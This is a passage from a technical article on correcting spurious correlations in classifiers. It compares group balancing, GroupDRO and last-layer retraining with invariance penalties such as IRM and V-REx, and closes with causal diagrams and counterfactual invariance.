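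The proofs assume a linear max-margin classifier, linearly separable training data, and groups with the same symmetric shape around different means. For normal distributions, the means also have to move apart as the sample grows, or the classes would overlap. The theorems cover bounded distributions and ones that statisticians usually call light-tailed, such as the normal. The paper's summary refers to "heavy tails", but the theorems don't cover truly heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto.

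Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced a trained network's features for Waterbirds to four dimensions, which retained about 99% of the variance. A linear classifier trained on these features reached 66% worst-group accuracy with all the data and 89% with a balanced subsample. Histograms of the features did not look uniform. These results from real data are consistent with the theory, but they don't rule out other explanations for the improvement.

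### GroupDRO adjusts the weights during training

Fixed weights treat all groups of the same size alike, even if some are much harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In their 2019 paper on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues developed a practical algorithm for this. It starts with a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

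- Draw an example from a random group and compute its loss.
- Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
- Update the model with the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight.

With a step size of 0.1, a loss of 2.0 increases a group's weight by 22% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.2 increases it by 2%. In the two-hospital example, the lung finding is equally reliable in all four groups, so the best solution gives them equal weight, as joint balancing does.

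The two methods differ when some groups are harder than others. For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as GroupDRO, but finding these weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, where GroupDRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

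Balanced sampling and GroupDRO gave different results in practice on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and where words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. Sampling the six groups equally often meant that a sixth of the examples drawn in training came from the same 1,521 sentence pairs, less than 1% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with balanced sampling, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training, and 77.7% with GroupDRO.

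GroupDRO has the same weakness as reweighting when a network fits every training example, because every group's loss is then near zero and there is little left to reduce. Under standard settings on CelebA, GroupDRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy. A much stronger L2 penalty raised GroupDRO's accuracy on this measure to 86.7%, and early stopping raised it to 88.3%. Neither change helped ordinary training, which fits the rare groups poorly when the model can't fit every example.

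The drop in performance from training to testing also tends to be larger for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a tuned constant. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for a group of 3,498. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

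### Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer

The methods so far train a whole network on balanced data or with adjusted weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often unnecessary. In most classifiers, many layers compute features and a last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Deep feature reweighting first trains a network on all the data in the ordinary way. It then keeps the features fixed and trains a new last layer on a small balanced dataset, preferably of examples the network has not seen. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

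Retraining the last layer on balanced data can work only if ordinary training has already produced useful core features. To test whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. The network reached 38.4% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A second network, trained only on birds against grey, reached 95.5%. The first network had learned to recognize the birds almost as well as the second, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

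Another experiment used the paired images of Shah and colleagues, in which networks relied entirely on a simple digit. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the more complex feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the match was perfect, this still worked if the other half of the image showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. A network can therefore represent a feature internally without using it in its predictions, although an extreme simplicity bias can prevent this.

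Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare training methods. With retrained last layers, ordinary training reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and GroupDRO reached 90%, and the group methods beat ordinary training by at most one or two points on any dataset they tested. The best GroupDRO models gained almost nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that GroupDRO works mainly by weighting existing features better.

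The same paper also found that a network pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after training. Most of the bird features therefore came from pretraining, and networks that started from random weights did poorly. On the other datasets, training on the task improved the features more clearly. The paired-image experiments don't depend on pretraining, so the original finding holds in some cases, but Waterbirds is weak evidence for it.

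Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) provided a second correction in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They used a dataset of skin images in which nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch on the skin and no malignant case does. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant images without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign images without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, making these benign images the new worst group.

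The new last layer did not use 96% of the features, but some of those it did use responded to both the lesion and the patch. Le and colleagues inferred this from maps of where each feature was active, and they acknowledge that such maps can be inaccurate. Patches also seem to have still affected the retrained model's predictions, since in both classes it was more accurate on images with a patch. One possible reason is that the model learned to tell real patches from pasted ones, which the researchers had to add to malignant images to create the missing group.

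When a single learned feature mixes the spurious cue with the core feature, retraining the last layer can't separate them. Schrouff and colleagues likewise point out that balancing in general does not by itself force a network to represent the two separately. Networks also sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers, and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. Last-layer retraining is still popular, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls it the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness.

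### What balancing requires

Joint balancing and GroupDRO need the cue's value for every training example, while deep feature reweighting needs it only for the small balanced set. Some researchers infer the value instead, which adds another source of error.

Balancing one cue leaves others in place. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks on digits with two cues, the colour of added noise and the position of a green cross, and balanced only the colour. Accuracy was 76.9% on data like the balanced training data, but 64.7% on data where neither cue predicted the label. Even with every cue balanced, the result may depend on the causal structure of the task.

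Every combination of label and cue must also occur in the data. If hospital B had no ill patients, the formula would divide by zero, and someone would have to collect or construct the missing cases, as Le and colleagues did. Very small groups cause a milder form of this problem, because subsampling shrinks every other group to their size and reweighting relies heavily on a few examples.

The number of groups also doubles with each added binary cue, so ten cues and two classes give 2,048 groups. The 1,000 scans in the hospital example would leave more than half of these groups empty, and collecting 100 examples per group would require 204,800 scans even if all groups were equally common.

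Researchers sometimes avoid this by treating each cue separately. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, records whether a comment mentions each of eight identities. Combining all eight with the label would give 512 groups, but the standard evaluation uses 16 overlapping groups, one for each pair of label and identity. Kirichenko and colleagues assigned each comment to the smallest group that contained it, then balanced the resulting groups. This requires far less data, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is independent of the cues, because two cues can jointly predict the label even when neither does alone.

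## What invariance penalties do, in theory

Training with an invariance penalty minimizes

average risk + λ × penalty,

where a domain's *risk* is the model's average loss in that domain, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. The methods differ in what they compare between domains, which may be the best classifier, the losses, the features or the gradients.

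### What each penalty compares

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed the best-known method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), in 2019. IRM splits a model into a representation, which computes features, and a classifier, which predicts the label from them. A representation is invariant if the same classifier is optimal for it in every training domain. IRM chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk.

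*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for the usual losses, a representation is invariant if examples with the same feature value have the same average label in every domain where that value occurs. Suppose most cows in photographs from Ireland stand on grass, while many cows in photographs from India stand on city streets. Grass then predicts "cow" more reliably in one country than in the other, so a representation that includes the background isn't invariant.

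IRM is hard to solve exactly, because the best classifier has to be found again whenever the representation changes. Its practical version, IRMv1, multiplies all the model's outputs by a number *w* and measures how each domain's risk *R*ₑ responds when *w* moves away from 1:

IRMv1 penalty = average over domains of (d*R*ₑ/d*w* at *w* = 1)².

The penalty is positive if making predictions more or less confident would lower the risk in some domain. If a cue is right 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, the best level of confidence differs between the two, so no single level avoids the penalty.

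The other penalties have the following forms, most of which follow *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026). For simplicity, the CORAL and MMD formulas compare two domains.

| Method | Penalty | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Mean of (*R*ₑ − average risk)² | Risks |
| CORAL | ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² + ‖*C*₁ − *C*₂‖² | Means *m* and covariances *C* of the features |
| MMD | Mean *k*(*a*, *a*′) + mean *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*a*, *b*) | Whole distributions of features |
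| DANN | −(loss of a domain classifier) | How well the features reveal the domain |
| Fishr | Mean over weights *j* of the variance of *v*ₑⱼ across domains | Spread of the gradients |

V-REx penalizes a model that does better in some domains than in others. CORAL originally matched only the feature covariances across domains, and a common implementation also matches the feature means.

In the MMD formula, *k* measures how similar two examples' features are. Here *a* and *a*′ come from one domain, and *b* and *b*′ come from the other. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, examples are as similar across domains as within them, so the terms cancel. DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from the features, while the main network learns features that prevent it from guessing correctly.

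Fishr computes a gradient for each training example, which describes how that example would change the classifier's weights. For each weight *j*, it computes the variance *v*ₑⱼ of these gradients within domain *e*, then penalizes differences in this variance between domains. Examples that contradict a cue tend to produce unusually large gradients, so a domain with more such examples tends to have a larger variance.

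CORAL, MMD and DANN ignore the label in their basic forms, so they would also penalize the lung finding in the two-hospital example. Whether a penalty should compare all examples or only those with the same label depends on the causal structure of the task.

### Colored MNIST as a worked example

The original IRM paper introduced Colored MNIST, and *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes its construction. Images of the digits 0 to 4 form one class, and 5 to 9 the other. The designers flip a random quarter of the labels, then colour each image red or green according to the resulting label. Finally, they swap the colours of 10% of the images in the first training domain, 20% in the second and 90% in the test domain. The flips and swaps produce the accuracies given earlier: 75% for shape, and 90%, 80% and 10% for colour.

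Two classifiers illustrate how V-REx works. One uses only colour and gives its predicted label a probability of 85%, which matches its average accuracy in training. Its cross-entropy risk in the first domain is −0.9 log 0.85 − 0.1 log 0.15, or 0.336. The other uses only shape and gives its predicted label a probability of 75%.

| Classifier | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 | Average risk | Variance |
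|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 0.0075 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |

The shape classifier's average risk is 0.140 higher, so it has the lower penalized loss only if λ times 0.0075 exceeds 0.140, which requires λ above about 18.6. Computing the variance by dividing by the number of domains minus one would halve this threshold.

A colour classifier can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident, which narrows the gap between its two risks. If it lowers its probability to about 68%, the shape classifier has the lower penalised loss only above a λ of about 45. A real network can use both features, and then colour stops outweighing shape at a λ of about 24. Test accuracy reaches 75% at that point, but colour still affects the network's confidence. Colour contributes 1.73 to the log-odds of the label without a penalty, and still contributes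 about 0.09 at λ = 1,000. Giving colour a small weight always lowers the penalised loss, because the average risk falls in proportion to the weight, while the variance grows only with its square.

IRMv1 also favours shape here. With squared loss and labels of +1 and −1, the derivative in its penalty is the average of (prediction − label) × prediction. A colour classifier that predicts +0.7 or −0.7 has derivatives of −0.07 and +0.07, because its predictions are too small in magnitude for the first domain and too large for the second. A shape classifier that predicts +0.5 or −0.5 has a derivative of zero in both.

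In the idealized version of this task, Kamath and colleagues calculated that a model trained the ordinary way gives the wrong label 90% of the time in the test domain. Its squared loss (halved, as is common) is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for a model that always predicts zero.

Neural networks came fairly close to this ideal in early experiments. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports 67.13% accuracy for IRMv1 with its original large-batch training, where 75% is the best a shape classifier can do. Such figures show what IRMv1 can achieve with suitable settings, but they are weaker evidence that someone without test data would find those settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, the 2019 paper used IRMv1 settings chosen partly by accuracy in the test domain, but arbitrary settings for ordinary training. When they instead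 trained 100 networks with random settings, IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But the IRMv1 network that scored best on the training objective did worse in the test domain than a model that always predicts zero.

### Cues that reveal the domain

IRM's condition applies only to feature values that occur in more than one domain. In the two-hospital example, hospital A's marker never occurs at B, so the condition does not constrain its use. A classifier that uses only the marker predicts an 80% probability of illness at A and 20% at B. These are the true rates, so changing its confidence would not lower its risk at either hospital, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. Its risk is 0.500 at both hospitals, so the V-REx penalty is also zero. Both penalties are also zero for the best classifier that combines the marker with the lung finding. Neither method would therefore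 remove the marker, however strong the penalty, whereas joint balancing would.

The example is unusually symmetrical, and unequal rates of illness could give V-REx something to penalize. The problem for IRM is more general. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies it with a version of Colored MNIST in which colour reveals both the domain and the class. In the first training domain, 90% of the images belong to class 1, and most of these are green. In the second, 10% belong to class 1, and most of these are blue. Class 0 is mostly red in both. The share of images with their usual colour, ρ, sets the strength of the cue. In the test domain, the classes are equally common, but red now mostly indicates class 1, so a rule based on colour alone is right only 20% of the time.

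A network can satisfy IRM here by using colour to infer the domain, then predicting that domain's more common class. The original Colored MNIST doesn't expose this weakness, because its two training domains have the same class frequencies and similar colours. As Guo and colleagues gradually changed the original dataset into the new one, IRM's accuracy fell.

The proposed remedy adds a second penalty that compares feature distributions across domains separately for each class. This penalizes features that reveal the domain, because they differ between domains even among images of the same class. One version uses an adversary, as DANN does, but also gives it the class as an input. All the models below were selected using only data from the training domains.

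| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Class-wise adversary alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM and class-wise adversary | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Training on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

Combining IRM with the class-wise adversary helped at the two lower strengths but not at the highest. The adversary had little effect without IRM, so the two penalties seem to exclude different solutions.

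Guo and colleagues also tried balancing the classes within each domain, which didn't improve IRM. Their balancing made the class independent of the domain, but red images still mostly belonged to class 0. Balancing class and colour jointly would also have removed the link between them, so this result is weak evidence against joint balancing as a remedy.

### IRMv1 can choose a worse predictor than ordinary training

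Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that occurs even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. They reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour, and made shape the more reliable one, wrong only 10% of the time. Colour was wrong 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. They then calculated the squared loss of the predictor from ordinary training, the one that exact IRM chooses, and the one that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

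| Domain | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | IRMv1 with very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour 20% wrong | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour 25% wrong | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour 90% wrong | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ordinary training does, and this reliance grows with λ, because IRMv1 tests only the effect of scaling all the predictor's outputs by the same factor. The predictor it chooses outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate the label +1, and 0.29 when shape indicates +1 but colour does not. Scaling these outputs up or down would not reduce the risk in any domain, so the penalty is zero. A classifier that adjusted the two outputs separately would do better, so exact IRM rejects this predictor.

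More training domains don't necessarily help. For a given predictor, the derivative in the penalty changes linearly with colour's error rate, so if the derivative is zero in two domains with different error rates, it is zero in every domain that differs only in that rate. Two colour-dependent predictors meet this condition, as do the shape-only predictor and the one that always outputs zero. With a very large λ, IRMv1 selects one of the colour-dependent predictors unless colour's average error rate in training is between about 29% and 71%.

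All three predictors in the table make the same decisions because shape always outweighs colour. Each is 90% accurate in every domain, so IRMv1's mistake affects only its confidence. The failure was also milder in trained networks. On a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ordinary training had similar test losses, although IRMv1 did comparatively worse when the network processed colour and shape separately.

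Exact IRM can also choose badly when there are several invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two, each using a different feature. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The second has a loss slightly below 0.47 in all the training domains but close to 0.50 in some others. IRM selects the second because its training loss is lower. Its loss can still be higher in other domains, because an invariant relationship between features and label doesn't guarantee an invariant loss.

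With finite samples, a truly invariant predictor can fail an exact test of invariance. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in three training domains by at most half a percentage point, about as much as random sampling might, and only the predictor that always outputs zero still met the scaling condition exactly. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but the problem returns if λ grows too quickly relative to the sample size.

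### How many domains are needed

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in 2021 that IRM can also fail when there are too few training domains. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues summarize the result in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023). The result assumes that the label shifts the mean of each core feature by the same amount in every domain, but shifts the means of the spurious features by amounts that vary between domains. It also assumes that all features have normally distributed noise and that the model receives a linear mixture of them. Even with unlimited data from each domain, a linear predictor trained with IRM or V-REx is guaranteed to ignore the spurious features only if there are more training domains than spurious features.

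Part of the reason is that, with ten spurious features and ten domains, the mean of some combination of these features shifts by the same amount in every training domain, so the combination resembles a core feature. An eleventh domain generally breaks this pattern. The theorem's result for nonlinear predictors is more pessimistic, since such a predictor can almost minimize the IRMv1 objective and still do no better than ordinary training in distant domains. Kamath and colleagues note that constructing this predictor requires training domains that barely overlap, so that the model can recognize each one and treat it separately.

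Some methods can need fewer domains than IRM for the same kind of data. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues proposed one that first finds the directions in which the features behave alike in all domains, then trains a classifier on those directions only. One version compares only the means and needs as many domains as IRM does. Another also uses the covariances, and two domains are enough if the spurious features have different variances in them. With ten spurious features, this version needs two domains instead of eleven. The guarantee still depends on the linear model, so for neural networks they apply the method to features from a trained network.

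Kamath and colleagues proved a more favourable result for exact IRM. If inputs take finitely many values, and every probability is an analytic function of some underlying parameters, almost any two training domains are enough to identify the invariant predictors. This is because an analytic function's values on any small interval determine it everywhere else. Continuity alone isn't enough, because the relationship between features and label could then change direction just outside the range of the training domains. The number of domains needed therefore depends mostly on how domains can differ, which can't be determined from the training data alone.

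### When IRM has an advantage

IRM can still be useful despite these failures. Ahuja and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in two situations. In the first, called covariate shift, the inputs change between domains, but the expected label for a given input does not. Both methods then approach the same ideal predictor, and they need almost the same amount of data when the set of candidate models is large.

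In the second case, the label influences the cue, or a hidden factor influences both. Ordinary training then keeps using the cue even with unlimited data, while IRM can get as close as desired to the predictor that ignores it. Guaranteeing a squared distance of at most ε requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as much data.

The proof covers linear and polynomial relationships and requires sufficiently diverse domains. The number of domains must grow in proportion to the number of inputs for linear relationships, and to the square of the number of inputs for quadratic ones. This is consistent with the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, since in both results IRM has an advantage only when there are many domains. Ahuja and colleagues corrected an error in an earlier version of the proof for linear relationships without changing their main conclusions.

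The theory was tested on four versions of Colored MNIST. In one version, selective sampling created the link between colour and label, and the expected label for a given image stayed the same in all domains. IRM and ordinary training performed similarly there, and neither was consistently better. In the other three, colour depended on the label, on a hidden factor that had flipped the label, or on both, and IRM did better at every sample size tested. Its advantage was not always large enough to be useful. When colour depended on the hidden factor, IRM's test error was 45%, compared with 70% for ordinary training, but random guessing would give 50%.

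Later work also improved the training procedure. Most IRM experiments on Colored MNIST had followed the original paper in computing every update from all 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues found that batches of 1,000 raised IRMv1's accuracy from 67.13% to 68.33%, and the average accuracy of seven IRM variants from 67.02% to 68.44%. Small batches make the updates noisier, which can help training escape poor local solutions. Three more elaborate techniques for large batches gave smaller average gains.

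Small batches can't correct the failures that Kamath and Guo described, because in those cases the wrong predictor scores better on the objective itself. Zhang and colleagues also criticized the usual practice of evaluating on a single test domain, because a model can do well there and still respond to colour. They measured accuracy across test domains with many different strengths of the colour cue.

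### Some penalties remove a cue and others only shrink it

Published in August 2026, the analysis by Wang, He and Cui explains why penalties with similar aims behave differently as λ grows. It borrows from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes, for example, how a magnet loses its magnetization at a critical temperature. In their simplest model, a feature *X* passes through two weights, *w* and θ, so the prediction is *w*θ*X*. The size of the product *w*θ, called the loading, measures how much the model relies on the feature. After training with squared loss, it equals

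loading = max(0, |*a*| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (*m* + λ₄γ).

Here *a* measures how strongly the feature predicts the label, *m* is the curvature of the training loss, and γ is the feature's sensitivity to the domain. The model also has an ordinary L2 penalty of strength μ on both weights. λ₂ is the strength of penalties on the internal feature *wX*, and λ₄ is the strength of penalties on the final prediction.

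The two types change the loading differently, as shown below for *a* = 0.5, *m* = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2.

| Strength | Penalty on the internal feature (λ₂) | Penalty on the prediction (λ₄) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

A penalty on the internal feature removes the feature completely at a strength of (*a*²/μ − μ)/γ, here 1.05, while a penalty on the prediction only shrinks it. When both weights, *w* and θ, are small, using the feature lowers the loss in proportion to *w* × θ. The penalty on the internal feature grows with *w*², which is of the same order of magnitude, so it can outweigh this gain. The penalty on the prediction grows with *w*²θ², which is much smaller, so some use of the feature always remains worthwhile. This matches the V-REx calculation, where colour kept a small weight even at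 λ = 1,000.

A core feature that differs less between domains than an equally predictive cue has a higher threshold. Any invariance penalty strength between the two thresholds removes the cue and keeps the core feature, although the core feature's loading may shrink. The thresholds also depend on the L2 penalty, which limits how much the model can avoid the invariance penalty by making *w* smaller and θ larger. Halving μ to 0.1 therefore raises the threshold in the example from 1.05 to 2.4.

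Wang, He and Cui used the same reasoning to classify existing methods. MMD and the version of CORAL that matches means can remove a cue at a finite penalty strength. Fishr, V-REx and covariance-only CORAL shrink it gradually. For V-REx, this classification assumes that all domains have the same risk when the model ignores its inputs.

Three methods behave less regularly:

- IRM's penalty contains terms with opposite signs, so reliance on the cue may rise and fall as λ grows, with sudden drops at large strengths.
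- GroupDRO reduces reliance on the cue at first but can then level off above zero. In this analysis it gives weights to whole domains, not to groups defined by label and cue. If the cue points the same way in every domain, no weighting of the domains can cancel it.
- DANN's effect depends on the current state of its domain classifier, so results can vary widely between random starting points.

The formula is exact only for this two-weight model. For other models, the theory describes behaviour only when the loading is close to zero, so experiments help show how widely it applies. In one experiment, Wang, He and Cui trained small models in 52 settings and estimated the strength at which the cue disappeared, without using the predicted value. They excluded 24 settings with too few usable measurements. The other 28 passed their quality checks, and the 20 they plotted followed the predictions.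 Networks with one to three hidden layers showed the same broad patterns, but at different strengths.

A harder test used handwritten digits with a quarter of the labels flipped and a bright corner marker as the cue. The marker predicted the label in four training domains, but its relationship to the label was reversed in the test domains. In one version, every domain contained the same digit images and only the markers differed. In the other, each domain had its own images, matched across domains by digit and approximate appearance. The table gives the network's response to the marker, relative to its response under ordinary training, and two AUC scores, for which 0.5 is chance. The first score measures how well the network recognizes the digits, using unflipped labels and averaging out the marker's effect. The second measures performance in the test domains.

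| Images | Method and strength | Response to marker | AUC, digits | AUC, test domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Ordinary training | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | MMD on means, 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | V-REx, 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different | Ordinary training | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

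With the same images in every domain, V-REx did as well as MMD, although in theory it can't remove the marker completely. The difference between removing and shrinking a cue therefore mattered little when the penalty was strong. Whether the domains also differed in harmless ways mattered much more. With different images in each domain, the penalties also acted on the digits' shapes, and test performance stayed only slightly above chance. Each domain also had a quarter as many images in this version, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of different images from the effect of fewer images. The version with different images is more realistic, because hospitals and cameras differ in many ways besides the cue.

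Small samples can cause similar damage even when a core feature has the same true distribution in every domain, because its sample average still varies by chance between domains. In a simulation with 256 examples per domain and λ = 100, matching the means put an accidental penalty of 2.86 on the core feature, compared with an L2 penalty of 0.2. With 8,192 examples per domain, the accidental penalty fell to 0.05.

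Features can also be stable only in combination. In another simulation, two features each varied between domains, but the variation cancelled in their sum, which predicted the label reliably. Penalties that treated each feature separately destroyed this sum along with the cue. Penalties that accounted for how the features varied together preserved the sum, but the researchers had given them the true pattern of variation. Data from a limited number of domains can't determine that pattern uniquely without further assumptions, such as knowledge of the causal structure.

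## When the causal structure favours one remedy

Knowing how the data are generated can show which features a penalty should spare, whether balancing will work, and whether the two remedies can be combined safely.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram represents each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow. In the two-hospital example, one arrow runs from illness to the lung finding and another from the hospital to the marker on the scan. Hospital and illness don't influence each other, but they can be correlated through *confounding* or *selection*. In confounding, a third variable influences both. For example, older people may live closer to hospital A and be ill more often. In selection, hospital and illness both affect which cases enter the dataset, as when A contributes mostly scans of ill patients and B mostly scans of healthy ones.

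Two effects of a common cause are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases where the cause has the same value. Two independent causes of a common effect become correlated among cases where the effect has the same value. For example, if a car won't start, finding fuel in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts: a core part that the cue does not influence, a part that the cue influences but that has no causal connection to the label, and an entangled part connected to both. They then distinguish two directions of causation.

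In the first causal structure, the label causes the input. An object determines what its photograph looks like, and a critic's opinion of a film, recorded as a star rating, determines what the review says. Genre may be a spurious cue, so that a model changes its predicted rating when "Adam Sandler" replaces "Hugh Grant".

In the second case, the input causes the label. Readers of a product review decide from its text whether to vote it helpful. The review's tone may be a spurious cue if, for example, books attract both upbeat reviews and generous voters.

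### Counterfactual invariance and its signatures

A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to a cue if changing the cue, and whatever the cue influences in the input, never changes the prediction. Writing X(z) for the input that would have occurred with cue value z, the definition is

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Counterfactual invariance is hard to check because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that any counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data.

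| Direction | Source of the link | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding or selection | Predictions are independent of the cue among examples with the same label |
| Input causes label | Confounding only | Predictions are independent of the cue over all examples |
| Input causes label | Selection only | Predictions are independent of the cue among examples with the same label |

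The last row also requires a *purely spurious* link, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once the core part and the cue are known.

The lung finding belongs in the first row, which is why a penalty that compares all patients wrongly discourages its use.

For reviews, the opposite mistake is possible. Suppose that detail makes a review more helpful, that half the reviews of either tone are detailed, and that product type affects both tone and votes. These invented counts describe 1,000 reviews:

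| Tone | Detailed, helpful | Detailed, not helpful | Brief, helpful | Brief, not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbeat | 225 | 25 | 125 | 125 |
| Critical | 125 | 125 | 25 | 225 |

A rule that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review selects half the upbeat reviews and half the critical ones, so it has the correct signature. But among reviews that readers found helpful, it selects 64% of the upbeat ones and 83% of the critical ones. Detail and product type both affect the votes, so comparing reviews with the same label creates a correlation between detail and tone. A penalty based on that comparison would reduce the model's reliance on detail, which is the feature it should use.

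Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT. In one experiment, the model predicted star ratings from clothing reviews in which altered versions of "the" and "a" served as the cue. They then switched the cue in each test review. As few as 1.4% of predictions changed with the matching penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the mismatched penalty. The mismatched penalty could also make predictions stable, but only by greatly reducing accuracy. In another experiment, where the text was again an effect of the label and sentiment was the cue, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

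For helpfulness votes, the researchers made the threshold for "helpful" depend on sentiment, so that label and sentiment agreed in 30% of the training reviews. A model trained without the matching penalty did worse than chance when label and sentiment agreed in 80% of the test reviews. The penalty made accuracy more stable across test sets but lowered it somewhat on data like the training data.

A theorem guarantees that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training remains the best one in other domains if the causal relationships and label frequencies stay the same and only the non-causal link changes. When the input causes the label and the link comes from confounding, the theorem also requires the link to be purely spurious and the effects of the core features and the confounder on the label to be additive. The invented reviews meet the additivity condition, since detail raises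 the share of helpful votes by 40 percentage points for either tone.

Invariance can discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review that is more helpful. A predictor that must ignore enthusiasm also has to ignore the extra length, even if length is useful in every domain.

The signatures also concern the cue itself, while many penalties use only the domain. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating the cue and the domain as interchangeable. If reviews come from several websites, for example, there is no reason to assume that the website doesn't affect a review's quality. When the label causes the input and the websites differ only in the confounder, the correct comparison is the same for website and cue, but Veitch and colleagues call this "essentially a coincidence".

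### Passing the test does not prove invariance

A predictor can have the correct signature and still depend on the cue for every prediction. In the review example, a rule could predict "helpful" only for detailed upbeat reviews and brief critical ones. If it predicts "helpful" for half the reviews of each tone, its predictions are independent of tone. Yet changing any review's tone without changing its level of detail reverses the prediction.

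Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that this gap is general. In their example, a binary outcome equals 0 with the same probability *p* for both values of a binary cue. If *p* is one half, the observed data are compatible with a model in which changing the cue changes the outcome never, always, or any fraction of the time. More generally, no set of independence tests puts any lower limit on how often a binary predictor's output would stay the same if the cue changed.

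They also proved that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those of variables that the cue doesn't influence. One exception is when the cue changes a count by exactly two, which doesn't affect whether the count is odd or even. Such exceptions require an exact coincidence, so if the cue influences every variable, usually only a constant prediction is invariant.

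Veitch and colleagues had already said that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and in their experiments the matching penalty made predictions more stable. The two papers are therefore compatible. A low penalty doesn't establish invariance, so a developer who can edit the cue in test examples should also check whether the predictions change when it is edited.

### Four diagrams and four experiments

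Schrouff and colleagues used this framework to study when joint balancing works. They compared four causal diagrams and trained models on artificial data for each. In three experiments, the task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5, and the cue was a band of red or blue noise at the top of the image. In the fourth, the task was to predict the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, and the cue was altered endings on common words. The table shows results on test data in which the cue no longer predicted the label.

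| Diagram | Training data | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
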